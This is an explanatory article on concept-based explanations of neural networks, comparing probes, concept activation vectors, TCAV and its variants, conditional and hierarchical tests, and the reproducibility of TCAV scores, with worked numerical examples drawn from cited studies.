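# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: flat, causal and hierarchical tests compared

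## Concepts, flat tests and three kinds of hierarchy

Concept-based explanations describe a trained neural network in terms of properties that people can name, such as stripes, a lab coat or good service. They belong to explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to show why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Many older methods score raw inputs instead. A saliency map, for example, shades each pixel of a photograph by how strongly it affects the output. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object that pixel weights may be at the wrong level of abstraction, because people reason by grouping similar examples into concepts. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) give the example of a radiologist who gains little from a heat map and wants to know whether a model took account of a lung nodule's size and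 spikiness.

### Layers, units and concept classifiers

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) illustrates the subject with a network that labels photographs of people by job. Suppose the jobs are doctor, cook and mechanic, and the concepts of interest are "lab coat" and "stethoscope". Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes the result on. The first layer receives the photograph's pixel values, and the last returns one score per job.

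A layer's activations for a photograph are the numbers that its units produce. A unit is a single neuron or, in many image networks, a convolutional filter, which slides over the picture and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, treat the unit as the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept. The best-known method at this level, network dissection, compares the area where a filter responds strongly with the area that people have outlined as, say, a stethoscope. It divides the overlap between the two areas by the total area they cover, and if the ratio passes a threshold, the filter counts as a stethoscope filter. But concepts can spread over several units, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which a combination of filters represented a concept better than a single filter did.

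For that reason analysts often read a whole layer at once. They collect photographs with lab coats and photographs without, feed both sets to the network, record the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and its verdict is "lab coat" when the sum is positive. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and the network itself stays as it was. The photographs need no job labels and need not come from the network's training data. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Its weights, read as a direction in the space of activations, form a concept activation vector (CAV).

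If the probe sorts new photographs well, the concept is decodable at that layer. The concept may still be present when the probe does badly, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present from whether it is linearly decodable.

### Four questions about one concept

| Question | For the lab coat | How an analyst checks |
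|---|---|---|
| Is the concept decodable? | Do the activations differ enough for a classifier to spot the coat? | Train a probe |
| Does it correlate with the output? | Do photographs with coats get higher doctor scores? | Compare scores across photographs |
| Does the network rely on it? | Does the computation of the doctor score use the coat information? | Alter the activations and run the remaining layers |
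| Would changing it change the output? | Would the same person score lower in a jumper? | Edit the photograph |

A yes in one row is easily mistaken for a yes in another, and the best-studied mistake of this kind is inferring reliance from decodability. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In some runs they used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses reached 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for this type of encoder fell from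 82.5% to 61.4%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example of a probe overstating the role of some layers and understating the role of others. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count shapes in synthetic images. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list that it uses to produce the final answer. In the last layers, a probe on patches containing a shape predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but the replacement flipped the prediction. At the very last layer, the replacement had no effect partly because no later layer uses the patch activations. The experiment also covered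 only one small network on toy images, with 20 image pairs.

A network may hold information that it does not use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing as one reason. The probe may also be detecting something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that works mainly by detecting which word is present, and a lab-coat probe could work by detecting white tiled walls. A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers call this amnesic probing, and according to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), it showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily correlate with a property's importance to the task.

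A network's reliance on a concept can also differ from the effect of changing that concept. Suppose the network responds to any large white area at chest height. Swapping the lab coat for a dark jumper lowers the doctor score, but a cook's white jacket would have worked equally well, so it is debatable whether the network relies on lab coats as such. Or suppose the coat raises the doctor score in clinics and lowers it in kitchens. The average effect over all photographs could then be close to zero, even though the network uses the coat every time.

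### Confounding and intervention

Two things can be correlated because a third causes both, which statisticians call confounding. For example, lab coats and stethoscopes can appear in the same photographs because both are used in clinics. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical training set in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier good enough to recognise bicycles regardless of whether cars are present. Editing the cars out of an image hardly changes this classifier's bicycle score, but a method that relies only on correlation can still return "car" as an explanation for "bicycle".

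Editing out the cars is an intervention, which means setting one thing, leaving everything else alone and observing the result. The average change in output across many such edits is the causal concept effect (CaCE). Interventions on photographs are hard to make. Goyal and colleagues point out that, for the concept "male" in a doctor classifier, the ideal edit would put a woman in the same clothes and position. Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as a uniform being white and being pink.

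Confounding can come from the training data or from the auditing dataset, the labelled examples on which the analyst runs the explanation method. A correlation in the training data may lead the network to learn a shortcut, in which case the concept does affect the output. A correlation in the auditing dataset doesn't affect the network, but it can still inflate the concept's score. This is the main criticism of probes and CAVs in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026). For example, if a brain-scan model relies on a person's sex, and sex correlates with income in the auditing dataset, income also gets a high score.

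### Testing a concept alone or given the others

Where nobody can edit the inputs, an analyst can at least compare like with like. Teneggi and Sulam give exact definitions. Write Ŷ for the network's score for one class, Zⱼ for the amount of concept j in the activations, and Z₋ⱼ for the amounts of all the other concepts on the analyst's list. A marginal test takes the concept alone. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data may lead the analyst to reject, is

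Ŷ ⊥ Zⱼ,

where ⊥ means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. A conditional test takes the concept given the others, with the null hypothesis

Ŷ ⊥ Zⱼ | Z₋ⱼ.

In their example of a dog classifier, "stick" may pass the marginal test because dogs in photographs often have sticks, but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a network outputs "doctor" exactly when it detects a stethoscope. Of 100 photographs with a stethoscope, 80 also show a lab coat, and of 100 without a stethoscope, 20 do. The network then labels 80% of the people in coats as doctors and 20% of the people without coats, so the coat looks very important on a marginal test. When the stethoscope is held fixed, the coat has no effect, because the network labels everyone with a stethoscope as a doctor and no one without.

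Conditional tests also have weaknesses. They adjust only for listed concepts, so if "stethoscope" is not listed, the coat looks important again. If coats and stethoscopes appear together in nearly every photograph, neither adds much information to the other, so a conditional test may flag neither, even if the network uses both. A conditional test also isn't an intervention, because it analyzes the photographs without changing them.

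Both tests apply to a whole population of photographs, but Teneggi and Sulam also define a version for a single input. The analyst fixes some of the concept values observed in one photograph, generates many sets of activations compatible with them, and records the spread of the network's scores. If also fixing the lab-coat value changes that spread, the coat matters for this photograph.

A flat test scores each concept or unit separately, with no structure among them. The standard example is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which scores a concept by the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept's activation vector raises the class output. A conditional test of single concepts is also flat, because it adjusts for the other concepts but still gives one result per concept. A test that estimates causal effects one concept at a time is both flat and causal,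 since flatness describes how the concepts are related to one another and causality describes the kind of evidence that links them to the output.

### Three things called a hierarchy

A taxonomy orders concepts from general to specific, such as animal, dog, husky or, in the job example, clothing, workwear, lab coat. Each link means "is a kind of". People usually draw up a taxonomy without looking at any network, so whether a network's activations follow the same order has to be tested empirically.

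A decision tree of concepts is a flow chart in which each branching point checks for one concept, such as a stethoscope, and each path ends in a predicted job. The tree can express combinations of concepts. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe a diagnosis that follows from symptoms A and B together, or from C and D together, but not from any mixture of the pairs. No sum of separate concept scores can capture that rule. They fit the tree to the network's outputs rather than the true labels because the aim is to imitate the network, including its mistakes. A concept near the top of the tree splits the network's outputs well, but it is not necessarily more general than the concepts below it.

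The third structure is a tree of clusters of units, with no named concepts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) introduces a method that groups a layer's units by the correlation between their activations, or between scores of their relevance to the output. The root is the whole layer, each cluster contains the smaller clusters below it, and the leaves are single units. Statistical tests start at the root and go down into a cluster only if the cluster itself passed. This partly solves the redundancy problem, since a test can detect two near-duplicate units as a pair when it could detect neither alone.

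Evidence for one of these structures is not evidence for another. A decision tree may agree with the network on 99% of photographs even if the network contains nothing like a taxonomy. The error guarantee for the tree of units holds for any tree the analyst fixes before testing, even a meaningless one, so it cannot show that the tree reflects how the network organises concepts. A clustering algorithm also returns a tree whatever numbers it receives. *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings* (2026) clusters a speech model's activations and then needs a separate matching score to measure how well the clusters match predefined classes of speaker.

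### Ways to validate an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the network does. Nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning in concepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats these proxies as rankings of explanations and traces their disagreements to the comparisons each proxy uses, how it assesses them and how it combines the results.

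One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network for which the correct explanation is already known. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of cabs and cucumbers that carried captions such as "cab". By varying the noise in the captions and the images, the experimenters obtained networks that used only the caption or only the object. They confirmed which one each network used by testing it with the caption or the object missing, since a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the network learned it. Rane and colleagues also test cases where the correct score is zero. They add an artefact to the audit images that was absent from the network's training data, so any sizeable score for it is an error. Tests with known answers are very good at exposing methods that fail, but passing them is weaker evidence that a method works, because a caption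 is far easier to isolate than a concept like good service.

Counterfactuals allow a more direct comparison. A counterfactual is the input as it would have been had one concept been different, for example the same doctor in a jumper. The analyst runs the network on both photographs and compares the actual change in score with the change implied by the explanation. This check is less reliable if the edit also smooths the skin or blurs the wall, because those changes can also affect the score.

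A statistical test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of flagging a concept for which the null hypothesis is true, provided the test's assumptions hold. Across 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the probability of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), can reach about 64%. Some methods keep the FWER below a chosen limit, but this guarantee applies only to the hypotheses as stated. Even with perfect error control, rejecting "the output is independent of the lab coat" does not establish whether the coat has a causal effect, and a failure to reject may only mean that there were too few photographs.

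Studies with human participants test either whether people recognise a concept or whether they can tell from an explanation what the network used. *FaCT* (2025) asked participants to rate 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 for how interpretable a concept each one showed. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people a highlighted concept in an image and asked them to pick the best match from five candidates. Both studies test recognition, but people can recognise a concept that the network ignores. The caption experiment set a harder test, in which fifty people had to work out from an explanation whether a network used the caption or the object. With saliency maps 52% got it right, and with TCAV scores nearly everyone did. This design works only where the experimenters have arranged for the correct answer to be known.

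Finally, an analyst can compare the results with outside knowledge. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* does this for a network that takes DNA sequences as input, matching the patterns that the selected units detect to a database of known protein-binding sequences. The network received no such sequences as labels, so the agreement is evidence that the units learned some biology. But agreement with experts can be a poor test of faithfulness in general. If the job classifier has learned to label anyone in front of white tiles a doctor, the faithful explanation is "white tiles", which would not match what experts know about doctors.

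## TCAV: testing one concept direction at a time

A probe can detect a concept without showing whether the network relies on it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV to help answer this by measuring how the output changes with a small step along the CAV.

### From examples to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes influence a network when it labels photographs as zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images from a search engine.

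The analyst then trains a probe to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The probe's boundary is a flat surface, or a straight line if the layer has only two units. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

The meaning of a CAV depends partly on the random photographs, because the classifier learns to separate the concept images from them. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explaining Explainability*, using a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers trained to separate images showing clinical features, such as irregular streaks, from random images reached only 50 to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the random images were replaced with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

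Next comes the network's response. Write f(x) for the activations that a zebra photograph x produces at the chosen layer, v for the CAV, and h for the function that the remaining layers compute, which turns activations into a raw zebra score. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The middle expression is the change in the zebra score per unit of movement along the CAV, for a vanishingly small step. On the right, ∇h is the gradient, a list of how fast the score rises with each activation. The dot multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds the products. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of an online book, that the result is positive when the angle between the CAV and the gradient is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more.

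The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity. If Xₖ is the set of inputs that carry the label k, and the bars count members of a set,

TCAV = |{x in Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|.

Take a layer with two units, a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) and three zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 |
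| Second | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 | −0.5 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The formula ignores the sizes of the sensitivities, so the score would still be 2/3 if the first one were 0.001. A TCAV score of 2/3 therefore does not mean that stripes account for two thirds of the zebra score. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that takes size into account.

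The second photograph also shows that a small change in the CAV's direction can greatly change the score. If another random set turned the CAV by about 11 degrees, to roughly (0.9, 0.44), its sensitivity would become −0.01 and the score would drop to 1/3. Unstable scores are a known problem with TCAV.

### The significance test

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of photographs, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a fresh random set. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average of the resulting scores differs from 0.5 by more than their scatter would explain. They also halve the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. At one layer of an image network, this procedure rejected CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores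 for zebras.

The software that they released works differently. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, whose authors include Been Kim, note that the code compares a concept's scores with scores from random CAVs instead of a fixed 0.5. Li describes this version as the standard recipe:

1. Collect at least 10 random sets.
2. Keep the concept set fixed and compute one TCAV score with each random set.
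3. Put random photographs in place of the concept photographs and compute the same number of scores again.
4. Compare the two groups of scores with a two-sided t-test.

In Li's example, which uses 50 images per set and 10 random sets, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass for the zebra class and "dotted" fails.

The choice of reference can change whether a concept passes the test. If random directions give scores anywhere between 0 and 1, that scatter makes the second version of the test harder to pass but doesn't affect the first.

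In both versions the analyst also chooses the number of runs, and with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant. Suppose the scores have an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Against a reference of 0.5, the concept passes easily with 500 runs and fails with 10. A pass therefore indicates a consistent difference, which may be tiny. Because the test is two-sided, a concept can also pass with a score near 0, meaning a step towards it usually lowers the class output. More runs won't reveal a flaw in the concept photographs, because every run uses the same ones.

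### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues replace the random set with examples of the other concept, which gives a relative CAV. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes this as a vector that points from the activations of one concept towards those of the other. With more than two concepts, the negative set combines examples of all the others, so a relative CAV for stripes can use both dotted and meshed textures.

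Yeh and colleagues recommend relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts matters most to a network, but not for finding whether a concept matters at all. Swapping the two sets of examples reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.7 for stripes against dots into 0.3 for dots against stripes (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). One of the two concepts will therefore nearly always score higher, even if the network uses neither. Many of the results that Kim and colleagues report come from relative CAVs.

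### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs captured the intended concepts by sorting pictures according to how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. The three striped images closest to a "CEO" CAV were all pinstripes, and the three necktie images closest to a "model women" CAV all showed ties worn by women. This suggests that the vectors were meaningful, but the link between chief executives and pinstripes also shows how easily a CAV picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept.

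They then applied TCAV to the image classifiers GoogleNet and Inception V3. Red scored high for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Arms scored high for dumbbells, which fits earlier work where images generated from a dumbbell neuron contained an arm. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and race was relevant to ping-pong balls. These results are plausible, but nobody knew the correct scores for these networks.

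Kim and colleagues used the caption experiment to fill that gap. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each network had a different noise level p, the probability that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced a picture's correct caption. They used pictures of the class for the image concept, and captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels for the caption concept.

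All four networks still classified cabs accurately on pictures without captions, and the TCAV score for the cab image was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept increased with the noise level. The scores were thus consistent with the networks' behaviour in both classes.

Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can do without them, but it may still use a caption when one is there, and the researchers allow that a network could learn to use both the image and the caption. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since a network trained on captioned pictures may do badly on uncaptioned ones just because they look unfamiliar. Accuracy and TCAV scores also measure different things, so 80% accuracy does not imply that the correct TCAV score is 0.8. The experiment can check whether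 the two rise together, but four networks and three classes give few points to compare. In a later caption test, directional derivatives had the wrong sign.

The human study used the same networks, but its participants never saw a TCAV score. The review by Yeh and colleagues says that people nearly always gave the right answer with TCAV, but the original paper reports no condition in which people used it. Kim and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them two kinds of saliency map for networks trained with 0% or 100% noise. In each of six tasks, a participant looked at four images with their maps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

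The 52% success rate with these maps is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led to the correct answer, the other kind did not. These results are good evidence against relying on the maps for this task, but they don't show how well people would have done with TCAV.

Schrouff and colleagues later tested whether concept scores help people predict a network's behaviour. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images a zebra. Participants with only basic information about the network were right 69% of the time. Accuracy was 65% among those who also saw concept scores for the zebra class as a whole, and 82% among those who saw scores for each image as well. The scores came from a modified version of TCAV, and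 the researchers point out that questions about single, often odd images may be a poor test of a class-level explanation. Still, the study provides no evidence that class-level scores alone make a network easier to predict.

The last application in the original paper concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to concepts that doctors use for that diagnosis and a low score to one they do not use. At level 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

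This is probably the best illustration of what TCAV is for, since the score gave an expert a specific hypothesis about the cause of a known error. But to confirm it, someone would have to edit the aneurysms out of the images, or retrain the network to ignore them, and see whether the errors went away.

### The case for TCAV

TCAV tests a trained network without retraining it, so users can choose the concepts after training. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then the class, need concept labels during training. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that requiring these labels assumes someone already knows which concepts matter, which isn't true of a poorly understood task. With TCAV, a hospital that begins to suspect its classifier of using a patient's sex can collect examples and test for it that week. The result covers a whole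 class, so users don't have to look for a pattern across hundreds of heat maps.

The approach also adapts to models that output a number instead of a class. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies it to software that grades people speaking a second language. The paper measures how well the concept direction lines up with the gradient of the predicted grade, and rescales the direction by the average size of the layer's activations so that results are comparable across layers and models.

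Practical obstacles limit the choice of concepts. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, note that people usually assemble concepts by hand and that a lack of easy-to-use software deters many non-experts. Li adds that labelling can be expensive and that an abstract concept such as "happiness" needs far more examples than a texture does.

### Is a concept a direction?

A CAV represents a concept well only if a flat boundary separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a simple case where no such boundary exists. A network learns to tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart, and in some layer the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any class from any other, but no straight line puts both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other.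 The network is trained to separate the classes, which need not make striped animals separable from plain ones by a straight line.

They propose to represent a concept by a region instead, which may consist of several separate clusters. The starting point is a measure of closeness κ between two sets of activations. The concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = (average κ between h and the concept examples) − (average κ between h and the non-concept examples).

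The concept density is positive where examples of the concept are more densely packed than examples without it. In practice, the concept activation region is the area that a trained support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, assigns to the concept. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside this region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two methods on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. The curved classifiers recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than the linear ones, above all in the later layers. The researchers also checked how well each score tracked the share of a class's inputs that actually show the concept, according to human labels:

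| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. It does, but this association is how often a concept appears in a class, not how much the network relies on it. Because TCAR uses no gradient, a network that detects yellow wings but ignores them when it names the species gets the same TCAR score as one that relies on them. Regions therefore improve on the probe but lose the part of TCAV that concerned reliance. They are also not always necessary. In a network that predicts mortality from prostate cancer, linear boundaries were enough to identify five grades of the cancer with 90 to 100% accuracy.

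Even where a flat boundary works, the direction may represent something narrower than its label. In a convolutional network, each position in the image has its own activations, so a CAV can encode where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which one class was "striped triangles on the left". A CAV built from stripes on the left got a high score for this class, but the score for a CAV built from stripes on the right often did not differ from the random level. An analyst whose example photographs all have the stripes on one side could easily miss this dependence on position.

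A CAV is also specific to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues could decode the concept "cross" with over 93% accuracy at every layer they tested, using their classifiers, but its TCAV score implied a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. They therefore recommend testing several layers.

### Does the gradient represent the network's behaviour?

The directional derivative describes a network's response to an infinitesimal step, which can be quite different from its response to a larger change. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the class probability could rise from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and the sensitivity would be positive in both cases.

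They also built a case in which the correct answer was known. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were randomly red or green. It classified every test image correctly, so its predictions on those images did not depend on colour. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs, and it found colour significant at two of the three layers.

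As a remedy they propose integrated conceptual sensitivity, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. With one choice of baseline the formula is very simple. If a stands for the activations, and λ for the amount of the concept to remove, the result for an input is

h(a) − h(a − λv),

which is the drop in output after a step of size λ away from the concept. In the bar experiment this measure stayed close to zero for colour. On photographs of basketball, ordinary TCAV gave scores of 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race, while the new scores for both were indistinguishable from those of random directions. The researchers warn that this does not prove the network unbiased. The method still depends on the quality of the CAV, and the user now has to choose a baseline too. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a software library that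 includes TCAV, offers a similar way out: it uses gradients by default but lets the user supply another method of measuring sensitivity.

### Can each concept be judged alone?

TCAV tests each concept separately, without accounting for the others. One problem is that correlated concepts can have CAVs that point in similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes, and "red" got a high score for striped triangles even though the network very probably did not use colour to recognise them.

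Combinations of concepts cause a separate problem, which remains even if the concepts are completely uncorrelated. Suppose a network's output is high when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. With a and b for the amounts of the two concepts, a smooth function that does this is

h = a + b − 2ab.

The sensitivity to A is 1 − 2b, which is +1 for inputs that contain only A and −1 for inputs that contain only B. If the class has equal numbers of these two kinds of input, the TCAV score for A is 0.5, and by symmetry so is the score for B. A test against 0.5 would then find no significant effect for either concept, even though the output depends only on A and B.

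Yeh and colleagues use a larger version of this rule to argue for scoring concepts as a set. Their completeness score compares the best accuracy that a classifier can reach from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the network:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If the output depends on whether an odd number of m independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time, the full list has a completeness of 1. Removing any one concept reduces completeness to 0, because the remaining m − 1 concepts predict the output no better than chance.

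## How reproducible a TCAV score is

A concept's TCAV score can change between runs because each run trains the probe on a new random set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept raises the class output, while 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

### Why more random photographs may not help

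Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept photographs fixed and increase the number of random photographs, N. They measure a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of the probe's weights over repeated runs. When the probe is a logistic regression classifier, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed direction as N grows, and that the activations of random photographs lie on all sides of the average concept activation. An input's sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

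The variance of the TCAV score can level off instead, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. In the earlier zebra example, a small turn of the CAV, to about (0.9, 0.436), changed the sign of one photograph's sensitivity and halved the score. More random photographs make such turns smaller, but even a tiny turn can change the sign for inputs with sensitivities very close to zero, which Wenkmann and Garreau call borderline points. Averaging over a large class does not remove this variation, because all inputs in a run share one CAV and a single turn can change many signs together.

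Wenkmann and Garreau varied N, the number of random examples, from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value, using models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. In most settings, the CAV became more stable as N grew, but the variance of the score stayed roughly constant. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance, where b is the variance that remains however large N gets. At one layer of a model that classifies film reviews, the fitted variance was 0.329/N + 0.0226. Increasing N from 10 to 300 therefore reduces the standard deviation only from 0.24 to 0.15, and on this curve a larger N would not bring it below 0.15. At one layer of an image network, b was 0.00134, a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion.

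The 1/N rule for CAVs is also only approximate. At the same image layer, the fitted variability of the CAV was 7.71/N + 0.0999, so at N = 300 most of it came from a constant that the theorem does not predict. The constant shrank to 0.0106 when the researchers computed the CAV without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of the random photographs from that of the concept photographs.

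The variability of some TCAV scores may still be falling slowly when it appears to have levelled off. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2026) models the sensitivity of one input, over repeated samples of N examples, as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive sign is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative for every N. If μ is 0.02σ, the sign is wrong 42% of the time with 100 examples, 36% with 300 and 2% with 10,000. Over the range that Wenkmann and Garreau tested, such an input would look almost as unstable as one with μ equal to zero.

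The concept photographs add another source of variation. For a CAV computed as a difference of averages, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the spread of the activations in the random and the concept examples, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. With 50 photographs in each group and equal spread, raising the random group to 5,000 only about halves the variance, because the second term stays the same. An analyst who reuses the same 50 striped photographs in every run never sees this second term, but another analyst with different striped photographs would.

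### Averaging over several CAVs

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several CAVs, as the original method does, to make it more stable. If the variance of one score is constant, the average of s independent scores has 1/s of that variance. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random photographs among different numbers of runs, the average varied less as the number of runs increased. Doubling the number of runs made their experiments take about 1.5 times as long.

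Their advice is the opposite for people who need the direction itself, such as engineers who add a CAV to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. For these users, a single CAV trained on as many examples as possible is better.

The analyst can avoid most of the computation in both cases. FastCAV, a method by Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the average activation of the concept examples and subtracts the average of all examples, so it doesn't need to train a classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times for this kind of calculation. Schnoor and colleagues show that a FastCAV equals the difference between the two group averages multiplied by n₁/(n₁ + n₂). It therefore points in the same direction as that difference and gives the same TCAV score.

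Wenkmann and Garreau also find that CAVs from trained classifiers and from averages are very similar, although similar directions can still give different results for borderline inputs. At the same image layer as above, the fitted floor for the variance of the score was 0.0003 with averages, 0.0013 with logistic regression and 0.0031 with the support vector machine, the original software's default. Averaging, which takes less computation, thus seems to be at least as repeatable, but the comparison does not show which CAV represents the concept best.

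### A smooth curve instead of a count

α-TCAV removes the jump at zero. Where TCAV counts 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise, Schnoor and colleagues use the normal distribution function:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α S(x)) over the inputs x in Xₖ.

A sensitivity of zero now contributes 0.5, and larger positive sensitivities contribute values closer to 1. The number α sets how steeply the curve rises. With α = 1, the three zebra photographs give:

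| Photograph | Sensitivity before the turn | Φ | Sensitivity after the turn | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.58 | −0.014 | 0.49 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.682 | 0.25 |
| α-TCAV score | | 0.56 | | 0.52 |
| TCAV score | | 0.67 | | 0.33 |

Part of this stability comes from moving all scores closer to 0.5. With α = 10 the score would fall from 0.66 to 0.48, and with α close to 0 it would be 0.5 for every concept and every network, which is perfectly repeatable but useless. The choice of α = 1 is also arbitrary, because doubling the length of the CAV doubles every sensitivity, which has the same effect as doubling α.

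Schnoor and colleagues therefore tie α to the uncertainty of each sensitivity, whose standard error τ is σ/√N in their model. They propose two settings for α.

With α† = 1/τ, the curve gives the probability that μ is positive, given the observed sensitivity and assuming that all values of μ were equally plausible beforehand. If the second photograph's sensitivity and τ are both 0.2, this probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. Ordinary TCAV records a 1 for the same photograph, which is why the paper calls it overconfident.

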